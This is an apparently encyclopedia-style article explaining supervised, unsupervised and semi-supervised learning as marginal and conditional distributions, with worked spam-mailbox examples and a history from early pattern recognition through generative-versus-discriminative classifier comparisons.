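# Supervised and unsupervised learning as conditional and marginal distributions, and the cases between them

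## What it means to model P(x), P(x|y) or P(y|x)

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs get better at a task by adjusting to data, rather than by following rules that a person wrote. Textbooks sort most of its methods into two kinds, supervised and unsupervised. A supervised method learns from labeled items, such as photographs with the name of the object in each or measurements of flowers with their species, to predict the labels of new items. The label comes from outside the item, often from a person. An unsupervised method learns from the items alone how they are distributed, for example which ones are common or which resemble each other. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville note in their widely used textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) that the word "supervised" comes from the idea of a teacher who shows the learner the right answers.

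Statisticians usually distinguish supervised from unsupervised learning by the probability distribution each estimates. Supervised learning estimates P(y|x), the probability of a label y given a data item x. Unsupervised learning estimates P(x), the probability of the item itself. These formulas make it easy to work out what each kind of learning can do, but they describe the actual methods only roughly.

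### One mailbox

Suppose, for example, that a mailbox holds 100 emails, 30 of which its owner has marked as spam. Each email is a data item, x, which records only whether the email contains the word "prize", to keep the arithmetic simple. The label, y, is whether the owner marked the email as spam.

| | Contains "prize" | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Not spam | 7 | 63 | 70 |
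| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The four inner counts, divided by 100, give the joint distribution P(x, y), which is how often each pair of item and label occurs. Spam with "prize" has a joint probability of 0.18, and ordinary mail without it has 0.63. The other distributions can be calculated from the joint distribution by adding and dividing. *Generative Models* (2026) defines the marginal distribution P(x) as the sum of the joint distribution over all the labels. Here P(prize) = 0.18 + 0.07 = 0.25. It is called "marginal" because the totals appear in the margin of the table.

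A conditional distribution describes one variable when the other is known. Of the 30 spam emails, 18 contain "prize", so P(prize|spam) = 18/30 = 0.6. Of the 25 emails that contain "prize", the same 18 are spam, so P(spam|prize) = 18/25 = 0.72. Only the denominator differs, but the probabilities have different meanings: 0.6 describes how spammers write, and 0.72 is how suspicious the owner should be of an email that mentions a prize.

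Bayes' rule converts one into the other. One can split the joint probability in either order,

P(x, y) = P(y|x) · P(x) = P(x|y) · P(y),

and dividing by P(x) gives

P(y|x) = P(x|y) · P(y) / P(x).

With the mailbox's numbers, P(spam|prize) = 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.25 = 0.72, which agrees with the direct count.

### Which variable goes behind the bar

Most textbooks describe supervised learning as modeling P(y|x). In *Unsupervised Learning*, a chapter of their textbook on statistical learning, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman split the joint density into Pr(Y|X) · Pr(X) and remark that in supervised learning Pr(X) is "typically of no direct concern". They describe unsupervised learning as the study of Pr(X) without a teacher.

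A common encyclopedia definition reverses the conditioning. It contrasts unsupervised learning, which infers the probability of the data, with supervised learning, which infers a distribution conditioned on the label. Read literally, that distribution is P(x|y). This describes some supervised methods correctly, although the wording looks like a slip. *To Describe or Construct Statistical Learning Models Using the Category-theoretical Language* (2026) defines a supervised model by P(y|x), then gives a second, "Bayesian" form consisting of P(x|y) and P(y). Ng's *CS229 Lecture notes* illustrate the two approaches with the task of telling elephants from dogs. Logistic regression models P(y|x) by fitting a line that separates the two animals. A generative algorithm models P(x|y), which describes what elephants look like and, separately, what dogs look like, and then compares them using Bayes'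 rule.

The useful quantity for classification is P(y|x), and computing it from P(x|y) also requires the base rate P(y). Suppose spam falls from 30 percent of email to 5 percent, but the wording of spam and other email doesn't change, so P(prize|spam) stays at 0.6 and P(prize|not spam) at 0.1. Then P(prize) = 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.125, and P(spam|prize) = 0.03/0.125 = 0.24, so most emails containing "prize" are now not spam.

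To generate a plausible spam email, we draw x from P(x|spam), which in this toy example means including the word "prize" six times out of ten. P(y|x) doesn't help, because it gives the probability of each label for a given email, but not how often such emails occur.

So the order of the letters does not separate supervised from unsupervised learning. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a review of how to validate AI methods in physics, classifies models of both P(x) and P(x|c), where c is an optional condition, as unsupervised learning. If c is a label that a person supplied, which the notation does not show, the same formula counts as supervised by the encyclopedia's wording and unsupervised by the review's.

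### What P(x) leaves open

Someone who knows P(x) perfectly may still know nothing about the labels. Suppose a second mailbox also has 100 emails, of which 25 contain "prize" and 30 are spam, but only 5 are spam containing "prize". P(prize) is still 0.25 and P(spam) is still 0.3, yet P(spam|prize) = 5/25 = 0.2. The word was strong evidence of spam in the first mailbox, but here it is mild evidence against spam, since a third of the emails without "prize" (25 of 75) are spam.

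The overlap could be any number from 0 to 25, so P(spam|prize) could be anywhere between 0 and 1 without changing either total. More unlabelled email can narrow this range only if the learner also assumes something about how labels relate to emails.

P(y|x) also does not determine P(x). If the number of "prize" emails in the first mailbox doubles to 50 out of 100, while P(spam|prize) stays at 0.72 and P(spam|no prize) at 12/75 = 0.16, spam rises to 44 percent of the mail. The best classifier stays the same, which is why Hastie and colleagues can set Pr(X) aside when prediction is the only goal.

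### Fitting a distribution to data

Counting works for the mailbox because x has two possible values. If x instead records the presence or absence of 50 words, it has 2⁵⁰ possible values, about a quadrillion, and nearly all of them will never appear in any mailbox. Hastie and colleagues say that estimating a density directly works comfortably for up to about three variables. Beyond that, one picks a family of distributions with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and searches for the values that fit the data best.

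The usual way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that give the observed data the highest probability. Suppose a model has one parameter, q, the probability that an email contains "prize". Under this model, the sequence of emails in the first mailbox has probability q²⁵ · (1 − q)⁷⁵, which is largest at q = 0.25, the share of those emails that contain "prize". A product of thousands of small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store, so in practice one takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum without changing the best q. Dividing that sum by the number of emails and reversing the sign gives the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability of what was observed in each email. A lower loss means a better fit. With natural logarithms, the loss here is 0.562 at q = 0.25 and 0.693 at q = 0.5.

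The loss has the same form for both kinds of learning. For P(x) it is the average of −log P(x) over the items, and for P(y|x) it is the average of −log P(y|x) over the labelled pairs. In *Machine Learning Basics*, a chapter of *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow and colleagues show that ordinary least-squares regression minimises the second loss, a cross-entropy, when P(y|x) is modelled as a normal distribution with fixed variance, centred on the prediction.

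In the spam example, a predictor that ignores the word and gives every email a 0.3 chance of being spam has a loss of 0.611 on the first mailbox. One that uses the word, with probabilities of 0.72 and 0.16, has a loss of 0.478. On the other mailbox, this second predictor's loss rises to 0.816, which is worse than ignoring the word. The model of P(x) has a loss of 0.562 on both mailboxes, so we can't tell from its loss that the mailboxes differ.

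The losses also add up, so on the first mailbox a model of the joint distribution has a loss of 0.562 for the word plus 0.478 for the label, or 1.040 in total. In a real email of several hundred words, almost all of the loss would come from the words, because the loss on a two-valued label need not exceed 0.693, which is the loss from giving each value a probability of 1/2.

### Rewriting one problem as the other

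The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a long item into factors, one for each of its parts:

P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂|x₁) · P(x₃|x₁, x₂) · …

For an email that begins "you won a prize", this is the probability of "you", times the probability of "won" after "you", times the probability of "a" after "you won", and so on. Every factor after the first has the form P(y|x), where x is the preceding words and y is the next word. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that one can solve the "ostensibly unsupervised" problem of modelling P(x) by splitting it into supervised problems, one for each part of x. Language models learn text this way. In *Unsupervised and Predictive Learning*, a lecture on deep learning, McAllester (2017) calls the next word a "label" and finds the same structure in predicting a photograph's colours from its grey version.

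The opposite reduction treats the label as one more part of the item. Learn the joint distribution P(x, y) with an unsupervised method, then compute

P(y|x) = P(x, y) / Σ P(x, y′),

where the sum runs over all possible labels y′. For the mailbox this is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07) = 0.72 once more. *Predictability, complexity and learning*, a paper from 2000, takes this view to its end: *Predictability, complexity and learning* treats each pair (x, y) as a single vector, which makes supervised learning formally a special case of unsupervised learning.

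One practical reason to derive conditional distributions from a joint distribution is missing data. A doctor seldom has the result of every test, and with n tests there are 2ⁿ possible sets of available results. Each set needs its own conditional distribution over diagnoses, and a single joint distribution yields them all. However, the necessary sums over the joint distribution are often too large for any computer to carry out, as *Machine Learning Basics* also mentions.

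Hastie and colleagues also describe a way to estimate P(x) through two-way classification. The experimenter mixes the real data with an equal amount of artificial data from a known distribution, labels the real items 1 and the artificial ones 0, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. Suppose the experimenter adds 100 invented emails to the first mailbox, and 50 of them contain "prize". The pool then holds 75 emails with "prize", of which 25 are real, so the best classifier gives such an email a one-in-three chance of being real. Because there are as many real emails as invented ones, these odds of 1 to 2 mean that "prize" is half as common in real mail as in invented mail. Half of the invented emails contain "prize", so P(prize) in real mail is 0.25. This method needs no hand labelling, since the experimenter already knows which emails are invented.

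Goodfellow and colleagues say that supervised and unsupervised learning "are not formally defined terms", because no objective test distinguishes a feature of the item from a target that a supervisor provided. Their book's example dataset, which records four measurements and the species of each of 150 iris plants, illustrates the difficulty. The species is a label for someone who wants to predict it, but anyone else could treat it as a fifth feature.

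Other teachers also lack a precise definition of unsupervised learning. Simeone calls the definition in *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) "rather imprecise". McAllester defines it as learning from "massively available data" and adds that this is not a mathematical definition. Goodfellow and colleagues informally define it as extracting information from data without people having to annotate examples. This doesn't fully separate it from supervised learning, because the same chapter allows supervised methods to use targets collected by a machine. Perhaps the most workable definition is in *The New Associationism* (2026), which describes unsupervised learning as a family of learning problems that share the structure of supervised learning and differ in how one obtains the labels.

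### Methods that estimate no distribution

Some standard methods fit neither formula. The clustering method k-means divides data into k groups. It places k centre points, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The output is a list of groups without probabilities, and often there is no single correct list. Given pictures of red trucks, red cars, grey trucks and grey cars, one run may separate the colours and another the types of vehicle, and *Machine Learning Basics* treats both results as equally valid. Supervised methods can be judged by their prediction error, but Hastie and colleagues complain that the effectiveness of unsupervised methods is largely "a matter of opinion".

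The support vector machine, a supervised classifier from the 1990s, computes a weighted sum of an item's features and outputs one class if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. Trained on the first mailbox, it could label an email containing "prize" as spam, but it would give the same label whether the probability of spam was 0.72 or 0.99.

Both textbooks cover such methods with looser wording. In *Machine Learning Basics*, unsupervised learning concerns P(x) "or some interesting properties of that distribution", and Hastie and colleagues likewise speak of properties of the conditional density. The definitions then include k-means, which searches for regions where P(x) is high, and support vector machines, which estimate whether P(y|x) is above or below one half. But they also exclude almost nothing, since almost any procedure run on data finds some property of their distribution.

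Reinforcement learning still falls outside this framework. A program observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible (Guestrin, 2022, in Stanford's *CS229*). For example, a mail filter might move an email to the junk folder and then receive feedback only on whether the owner moved it back. The filter's policy can be written as P(action|state), which has the same form as P(y|x). But there is no set of correct actions whose frequencies the policy should match, and the filter's own choices determine which emails it gets feedback on. A policy that always takes the highest-reward action can be ideal even if no person or dataset provides an example of that behavior.

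## Two kinds of learning and two kinds of classifier, 1950s to 2014

### With a teacher and without one

The distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning took shape in pattern recognition, the branch of engineering that began in the 1950s to build machines for reading printed characters and detecting signals in noise. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), a collection edited by Ashok Agrawala, reprints two early designs that learn from labelled examples. C. K. Chow's 1957 character reader starts from P(x|y), the distribution of images x for each character y, and picks the character with the lowest expected loss from error. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and adjusts the weights after a wrong answer, without modelling what the characters look like. Chow's design would now be called a generative classifier, because it models P(x|y) and P(y) and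 gets P(y|x) from Bayes' rule, while the perceptron is discriminative because it maps inputs directly to labels.

Labels were hard to obtain, and a machine in the field often had no teacher to supply them. Fralick (1967), in *Learning to recognize patterns without a teacher*, considered a machine whose designer knows the statistics of the patterns except for a finite set of parameters. The machine learns about those parameters from the patterns it is recognising. A year earlier, John Spragins's review *Learning without a teacher* had sorted the proposed methods into six classes, one of which was guessing a sequence of hypotheses.

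A machine can guess each label and then learn from the guess as if a teacher had supplied it, but early mistakes then lead to later ones. The exact alternative weighs every possible labelling by its probability. With two possible labels and 100 emails, there are 2¹⁰⁰ labellings, about 10³⁰, so nobody could do this directly.

In the 1974 survey that opens *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, Laveen Kanal recalls that for years the nearest thing to a pattern recognition textbook was a 1965 monograph by Nils Nilsson. By 1974 there were more than half a dozen textbooks. Richard Duda and Peter Hart's *Pattern Classification and Scene Analysis* (1973) has one chapter on parameter estimation and supervised learning and another on unsupervised learning and clustering, so the modern names were in use by then.

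### Splitting a mixture

These engineers had a narrower aim than describing P(x) for its own sake. They wanted the classifier that a teacher would have given them. The designer of a character reader knows that every image shows some letter, and lacks only the record of which one. The distribution of unlabelled images is then a mixture, a weighted sum of the distributions for the separate letters:

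P(x) = Σ P(y) · P(x|y),

where the sum runs over the labels. Anyone who can recover the parts from the sum can apply Bayes' rule and classify.

Recovering the separate distributions from their mixture requires an assumption about their shape. In the first mailbox, P(prize) = 0.25 = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, which is the true split into spam and other mail. But a mailbox that is half spam, where half the spam and none of the other mail mentions prizes, gives the same probability, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. Duda and Hart warn of this ambiguity with a similar yes-or-no example. By contrast, Henry Teicher proved in 1963 that a mixture of finitely many normal distributions (bell curves, also called Gaussians) can be split into normal distributions in only one way, apart from the order of the parts.

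In 1977 Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin published the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general method for fitting distributions when the labels are hidden. It alternates between estimating the labels and refitting the distributions, and it unified many earlier special cases.

Suppose five emails have lengths of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 hundred words, and we model them as a mixture of two normal distributions, A and B. To keep the arithmetic short, we fix both variances at 1. We start with poor guesses: a mean of 3 for A, a mean of 4 for B, and equal weights. The expectation step uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that each email came from A rather than B.

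| Length (hundreds of words) | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Total | 2.47 | 2.53 |

The maximisation step treats these probabilities as fractions of an email. B's fractions add up to 2.53 emails, so its new weight is 2.53/5 = 0.51. Its new mean is the average length weighted by the last column, which is 5.50. The same calculation gives a mean of 2.06 for A. This round reduces the cross-entropy loss from 3.24 to 2.05. After two more rounds the means are 2.00 and 6.49 and the weights are 0.60 and 0.40, so the algorithm has separated the three short emails from the two long ones.

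Dempster and colleagues proved that no round can make the fit worse, but the rounds may not reach the best fit. If A and B start with the same mean, every email splits evenly between them, and both means move to 3.8 and stay there.

EM also can't determine which group is spam. If we had started A at 4 and B at 3, the two groups would have swapped letters and P(x) would have been the same. A couple of labelled emails would be enough to identify the spam group, provided that the groups correspond to spam and non-spam. But length might instead separate newsletters from personal notes, with spam in both groups.

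### One learning rule for both distributions

In 1985 David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described a network, the Boltzmann machine, that can learn either a joint or a conditional distribution by nearly the same procedure. It consists of units that are on (1) or off (0). Each unit has a bias b, and each connected pair has a weight w. For the mailbox we need two units, x for the word "prize" and y for spam, and the network gives each of the four states the probability

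P(x, y) = exp(b_x·x + b_y·y + w·x·y) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all four states, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula comes from physics, where states with lower energy are more common.

The learning rule compares how often both units are on in the data with how often both are on when the network runs freely, moving among its states. It raises w if the first frequency is larger and lowers it if the second is. Each bias follows the same rule, using the frequency with which its single unit is on. To learn a conditional distribution instead, one holds the input unit x at its value in the data during the free run, so that only y varies. Here are the frequencies at the start of training, when all biases and weights are zero.

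| | In the data | Free run | Free run with x held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on (adjusts w) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| "Prize" on (adjusts b_x) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Spam on (adjusts b_y) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With x held fixed, "prize" has the same frequency in both runs, so b_x never changes and the network learns nothing about how common the word is. The first step also raises w, whereas with the fully free run it lowers w because the network at first turns everything on too often.

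Both versions nevertheless end with w = 2.60 and b_y = −1.66, so P(spam|prize) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.94)) = 0.72. The fully free version also learns b_x = −2.20, which gives it the whole table. If nobody has recorded the spam labels, y becomes a hidden unit that varies in both runs, and the network learns only P(x). The mixture problem then returns, because the network can match P(prize) = 0.25 even if its hidden unit is unrelated to spam.

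Z is hard to compute for larger networks. With 50 units it is a sum of 2⁵⁰ terms, so Ackley and colleagues estimated the free-run frequencies by sampling, which was very slow.

### Vapnik's advice

The two versions agree on the mailbox because three parameters can fit a table of four proportions exactly. No practical model fits the joint distribution of all the words in an email exactly, so it matters which distribution the model is trained to match. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) quotes the advice of Vladimir Vapnik, a co-inventor of the support vector machine, to "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". Modelling P(x|y) in order to classify is such a step, because it means estimating how spammers greet people, how long their sentences are and which font they use, even when none of this helps to tell spam from other mail. An imperfect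 model trained this way may describe easily classified emails better but be less accurate near the boundary between the labels.

This argument is persuasive when labelled data are plentiful. It is weaker when they are scarce, because an assumption about P(x|y) also provides information. If the assumption is roughly right, a few examples may be enough to determine the classifier. Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan set out to measure this trade-off.

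### Naive Bayes against logistic regression

Ng and Jordan compared two classifiers that draw the same kind of boundary and differ only in how they choose it. Naive Bayes is the generative one. It assumes that the features of an item are independent of each other once the label is known, so it needs only the frequency of each word in spam and in other mail. It was an early method for text, as *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) recounts in a summary of text classifiers. To classify an email, naive Bayes adds up one term per word:

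log [P(spam|x) / P(not spam|x)] = log [P(spam) / P(not spam)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ|spam) / P(xᵢ|not spam)].

With yes-or-no features, the right-hand side is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. Logistic regression, the discriminative counterpart, uses a sum of the same form. But as *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) explains, logistic regression fits the weights directly, without computing a density ratio for each feature.

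The independence assumption can cause errors. Suppose "winner" appears in exactly the emails that contain "prize". In the first mailbox "prize" is six times as common in spam as in other mail, so it raises the odds of spam from 3 to 7 to 18 to 7, a probability of 0.72. Naive Bayes multiplies by six twice and gets 0.94. If the email also contains something five times as common in ordinary mail, the correct odds of spam fall to about 1 to 2 and the email should go through, but naive Bayes still gives odds of about 3 to 1. Logistic regression can avoid the error by giving each of the two words half the weight it would get alone.

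This is why, with unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well. Ng and Jordan's proof takes a version of it that minimises the number of training errors. That version converges to the best linear classifier there is, and naive Bayes, being one linear classifier among many, cannot beat it. (Most software maximises the likelihood of the labels instead, which is close but not the same.)

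With limited data the order can reverse. Logistic regression with n features needs on the order of n examples to approach its best error, and in the worst case it cannot do with fewer. Naive Bayes may need only on the order of log n, because it estimates each word's frequency separately. With m examples of a label, the chance that one estimated frequency is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²m). There are 2n such frequencies, so the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most 4n·exp(−2ε²m). To keep this below 5 percent with ε = 0.1, one needs about 415 examples of each label for 50 words, and about 645, roughly half again as many, for 5,000 words.

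Accurate frequencies still do not guarantee accurate classification. If many emails have scores close to zero, small errors in each term can add up and put those emails in the wrong class. Ng and Jordan therefore also assume that scores rarely fall near zero. This holds, for instance, if a fixed share of the features carry real information about the label and the independence assumption is true. The log n result therefore covers favourable cases, but it is compared with a worst-case result for logistic regression.

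Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 datasets from a public repository, eight with continuous features and seven with discrete ones, including medical records, handwritten digits and congressional votes. For each training-set size, they averaged the error over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. Naive Bayes usually did better at first, and logistic regression usually caught up or overtook it as the training set grew. They mention "a few cases" in which logistic regression did not catch up, mostly in very small datasets.

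Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, counted six such cases among the 15 datasets, four of them among the seven discrete datasets. When they repeated the experiments, they found the two regimes in all eight continuous datasets and in three of the seven discrete ones. The continuous count fell to six when they replaced naive Bayes with a generative classifier that allows features to be correlated.

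Xue and Titterington's simulations are stronger evidence against the general claim. When they drew data from normal distributions that satisfied the generative model's assumptions, the generative classifier did better at every training size. When the data came from strongly skewed distributions, logistic regression did better with large samples, and they found no convincing evidence that the generative classifier learned faster. They conclude that the choice depends on whether one has more trust in one's model of P(y|x) or of the joint distribution. That seems right, though their simulated items had only two features, and n and log n hardly differ when n = 2.

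Bradley Efron showed in 1975 that if the data are normally distributed, logistic regression is a third to a half less efficient than the generative alternative, even with large samples. Ng and Jordan respond that his comparison assumes the generative model is true, and that he allowed all the features to be correlated, which requires estimating far more parameters than naive Bayes does.

### The same contest with modern networks

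For most of the following two decades, discriminative classifiers prevailed in practice, partly because no one had good models of P(x|y) for images or long texts. Such models now exist, and researchers have rerun the comparison.

Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trained text classifiers from scratch in 2,835 runs on nine datasets, using from 128 examples up to the full training set. All used the transformer, the network design behind current language models. One of the generative classifiers puts the label in front of the text and predicts the text word by word. To classify, it computes the probability of the text after each possible label and picks the label that gives the highest. With 12 layers, this classifier and another generative one beat the discriminative network on small training sets, and their lead shrank as the data grew, much as Ng and Jordan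 predicted. With a single layer, the generative classifiers were never ahead. All methods performed near chance on little data, and only the discriminative one kept improving with more. So a generative classifier needs enough capacity to model the text before its assumptions can help. Kasa and colleagues used no pretrained models, which limits how far the result applies to classifiers built on today's large language models.

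Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, study what happens when the test data differ from the training data. They argue that a discriminative classifier can satisfy its training objective with a shortcut, such as recognising a water bird by the lake behind it. Once the shortcut explains most of the labels, the classifier gains little by learning anything else. A generative classifier, which models P(x|y), has to account for the bird as well as the lake. For images they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture. The classifier adds noise to an image, predicts that noise under each candidate label, and picks the label with the smallest error. The table compares their generative classifiers with the best of four discriminative methods in each column. "Shifted" means either new conditions, such as a hospital absent from the training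 data, or the group of items on which the classifier does worst.

| Dataset | Ordinary test: discriminative | Ordinary test: generative | Shifted: discriminative | Shifted: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds and backgrounds) | 90.8% | 96.8% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 94.1% | 91.2% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 52.1% | 62.8% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
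| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers score higher on every shifted test, but only by half a point on CelebA. On CivilComments, they gain three points on the shifted test but lose eleven on ordinary data. The image comparison is also confounded, because the two kinds of classifier used different network designs as well as different objectives.

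Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, compared diffusion and discriminative classifiers with similar designs. On the tissue slides, with the larger of two model sizes, the diffusion classifier scored 52.5 percent at the new hospital and an ordinary discriminative transformer scored 53.8 percent, so the diffusion classifier no longer had the advantage that Li and colleagues found there. It still had a clear lead in the worst group on CelebA and the satellite images.

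Their own classifier cuts a picture into 256 pieces and predicts them one after another in random order, given a label. Averaged over 20 orders, it reached 76.3 percent on the slides. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, its largest version scored 81.3 percent, against 82.7 percent for DINOv2, a strong discriminative method. It beat DINOv2 on three of five altered versions of the test, scoring 45.9 percent against 35.4 on sketches, for example, but scored only 23.3 percent against 34.5 on a set of photographs chosen to be hard. It also needs much more computation, because 20 orders and 1,000 candidate labels make 20,000 sequences to score for each picture, while DINOv2 processes the picture once.

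Modelling P(x|y) does not by itself make a classifier robust. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) built a classifier that models P(x|y) by predicting an image from coarse to fine. On 100 ImageNet categories, its accuracy was within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier's with an 89th of the computation, but it did not show the same robustness to shifted data.

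Some recent comparisons use "generative" and "discriminative" in a different sense. Pang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative classifiers*, call a model generative if it takes a video and generates the name of the action, such as "add onion", one token at a time. On a set of kitchen videos, this model had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 16.7, while a version that picks from a fixed list of actions scored 23.2. Both model P(y|x), so the result is not evidence for or against Vapnik's advice. Pang and colleagues attribute the gap to action names that share words, and they show that the two methods become equivalent when each action has its own single token.

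### Telling real data from artificial data

Vapnik advises against density estimation when the goal is classification. Conversely, Hastie and colleagues estimate a density by training a classifier to distinguish real emails from invented ones.

The method rests on a short derivation. Let p(x) be the unknown distribution of real items and q(x) the known distribution of artificial ones, mixed in equal numbers. A classifier outputs D(x), its probability that x is real. Up to a constant factor, items of type x contribute

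−p(x)·log D(x) − q(x)·log(1 − D(x))

to its cross-entropy loss. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), so the best classifier is

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The classifier's odds, D(x)/(1 − D(x)), equal the density ratio p(x)/q(x). Multiplying them by the known density q(x) gives the unknown density, p(x) = q(x) · D(x)/(1 − D(x)).

In practice the artificial data must resemble the real data. If the invented emails are random strings of words, almost any classifier can spot them, and D(x) will be close to 1 for every real email. An output of 0.999 implies a ratio of 999 and 0.9999 implies 9,999, so a difference that barely affects the classifier's loss changes the estimated density tenfold.

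Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen's noise-contrastive estimation (2010) applies the same idea to models such as the Boltzmann machine, whose Z is too large to compute. Maximum likelihood can't treat Z as another adjustable parameter, because shrinking Z raises every probability and the fit seems to improve without limit. Training a classifier avoids this problem. Suppose a model gives "prize" a score of 1 and its absence a score of 3, so the correct Z is 4, and half of the invented emails contain "prize". With Z = 4, the model's probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75, and the formula for D(x) gives 1/3 and 3/5, which are the shares of real mail among the pool's emails with and without "prize". With Z = 2, the outputs rise to 1/2 and 3/4. The classifier now overestimates the chance that an email is real, so its loss goes up. Fitting the classifier therefore finds Z along with the other parameters.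 Gutmann and Hyvärinen proved that the estimates converge to the true values as the data grow, if the model can represent the real distribution and the noise covers everything that occurs in the real data.

The remaining weakness is the choice of noise. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jean Pouget-Abadie and colleagues replaced the fixed noise distribution with a second network that learns. In their generative adversarial network, a generator turns random numbers into artificial items and a discriminator classifies items as real or artificial. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's classification and changing the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes.

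In the mailbox example, suppose a generator writes "prize" in half of its emails. The ideal discriminator then outputs 1/3 for emails with "prize" and 3/5 for emails without it. Its loss is 0.659, slightly better than the 0.693 of a coin toss. Because emails without "prize" pass as real more often, the generator shifts towards them. When "prize" appears in a quarter of its output, p(x) and q(x) are equal, D(x) is 1/2 everywhere, and no discriminator can do better than a coin toss. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues proved that in general this balance occurs only when the generator's distribution matches the real one. Generators often fail to reach it and produce only a few convincing kinds of output.

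The discriminator is an ordinary supervised classifier of the discriminative kind, but the result is a model of P(x) learned from unannotated data. One can only sample from this model. In noise-contrastive estimation, q(x) is a known formula, so one can calculate p(x) from the classifier's odds. A generator network usually has no such formula, and at the balance point the odds are 1 to 1 for every email, common or rare, so they don't show how probable an email is.

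## When unlabelled data help to predict labels, 1995 to 2026

Labelling data usually costs much more than collecting it. A hospital may hold a million scans, of which specialists have diagnosed a few hundred. Semi-supervised learning uses both the labelled and the unlabelled items. The unlabelled items only provide information about P(x), so they can improve on supervised learning only if a better estimate of P(x) leads to a better estimate of P(y|x). The two mailboxes had the same P(x), but the word "prize" had opposite meanings in them, so knowing P(x) doesn't help to predict labels without an assumption about how the labels relate to the data.

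### Two humps and a flat line

Suppose each item is a single number, x, and belongs to one of two equally common classes. Values in both classes are normally distributed with variance 1, but the mean is −2 in class A and +2 in class B. The density of the unlabelled data has two humps with a valley at 0. A learner who knows that P(x) is a mixture of two such normal distributions can find both centres from unlabelled data, for example with EM, and place the boundary halfway between them, at 0. This is the best possible boundary, although 2.3 percent of items fall on the wrong side.

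The learner now needs labels only to decide which side to call A. With one labelled item, the learner can give that item's label to the side it lies on. This fails only if the item is on the wrong side, which has a probability of 2.3 percent. With three labelled items and a majority vote, at least two would have to be on the wrong side, so the chance of error falls to 3 × 0.0228² × 0.977 + 0.0228³, or about 0.15 percent. A learner who also gives more weight to items far from 0, where the classes hardly overlap, can reduce it to about 0.03 percent.

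Suppose instead that x is spread uniformly between 0 and 10, and the label changes from A to B at some unknown point. Even if the learner knows P(x) perfectly, that point could be anywhere in the interval. The learner has to locate it from labelled items that fall close to it, and needs hundreds of labelled items to be fairly sure of mislabelling at most 1 percent of the data.

### The value of one more label

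In 1995, Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover analysed the favourable case in general. They assumed that unlabelled data are unlimited and that the mixture can be split into its two classes in only one way. Without labels, the error is 1/2, since the learner can only guess which class is which. The first label reduces it to 2R(1 − R), where R is the error of the best possible classifier. In the example this is 2 × 0.0228 × 0.977, or 4.4 percent. Each further label divides the remaining excess over R by a roughly constant factor, about seven for the two humps.

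In 1996 Castelli and Cover dropped the assumption that the learner knows how common each class is. If the learner knows the distributions of A and B and only has to estimate their shares, unlabelled items can partly replace labelled ones. The value of an unlabelled item relative to a labelled one is the ratio of the Fisher information each carries about the shares. For the two humps this ratio is 0.93, because an item's position nearly always reveals its class. If the centres were at −0.5 and +0.5, the ratio would be only about a fifth. But if the learner also doesn't know which distribution belongs to which class, it needs some labels, and they found these exponentially more valuable than unlabelled items.

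### Seeger's independence argument

Castelli and Cover's learner models P(x|y), as a generative classifier does. The situation is different for a discriminative classifier, as Seeger (2002), in *Learning with labeled and unlabeled data*, showed with a short calculation. Let θ stand for the parameters of P(y|x) and μ for those of P(x). The probability of all the data is then a product of two factors:

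P(data | θ, μ) = P(labels | labelled items, θ) · P(all items | μ).

The unlabelled items appear only in the second factor, which doesn't contain θ. If θ and μ are also independent under the learner's prior, so that P(θ, μ) = P(θ) · P(μ), then the posterior for θ doesn't depend on the unlabelled items.

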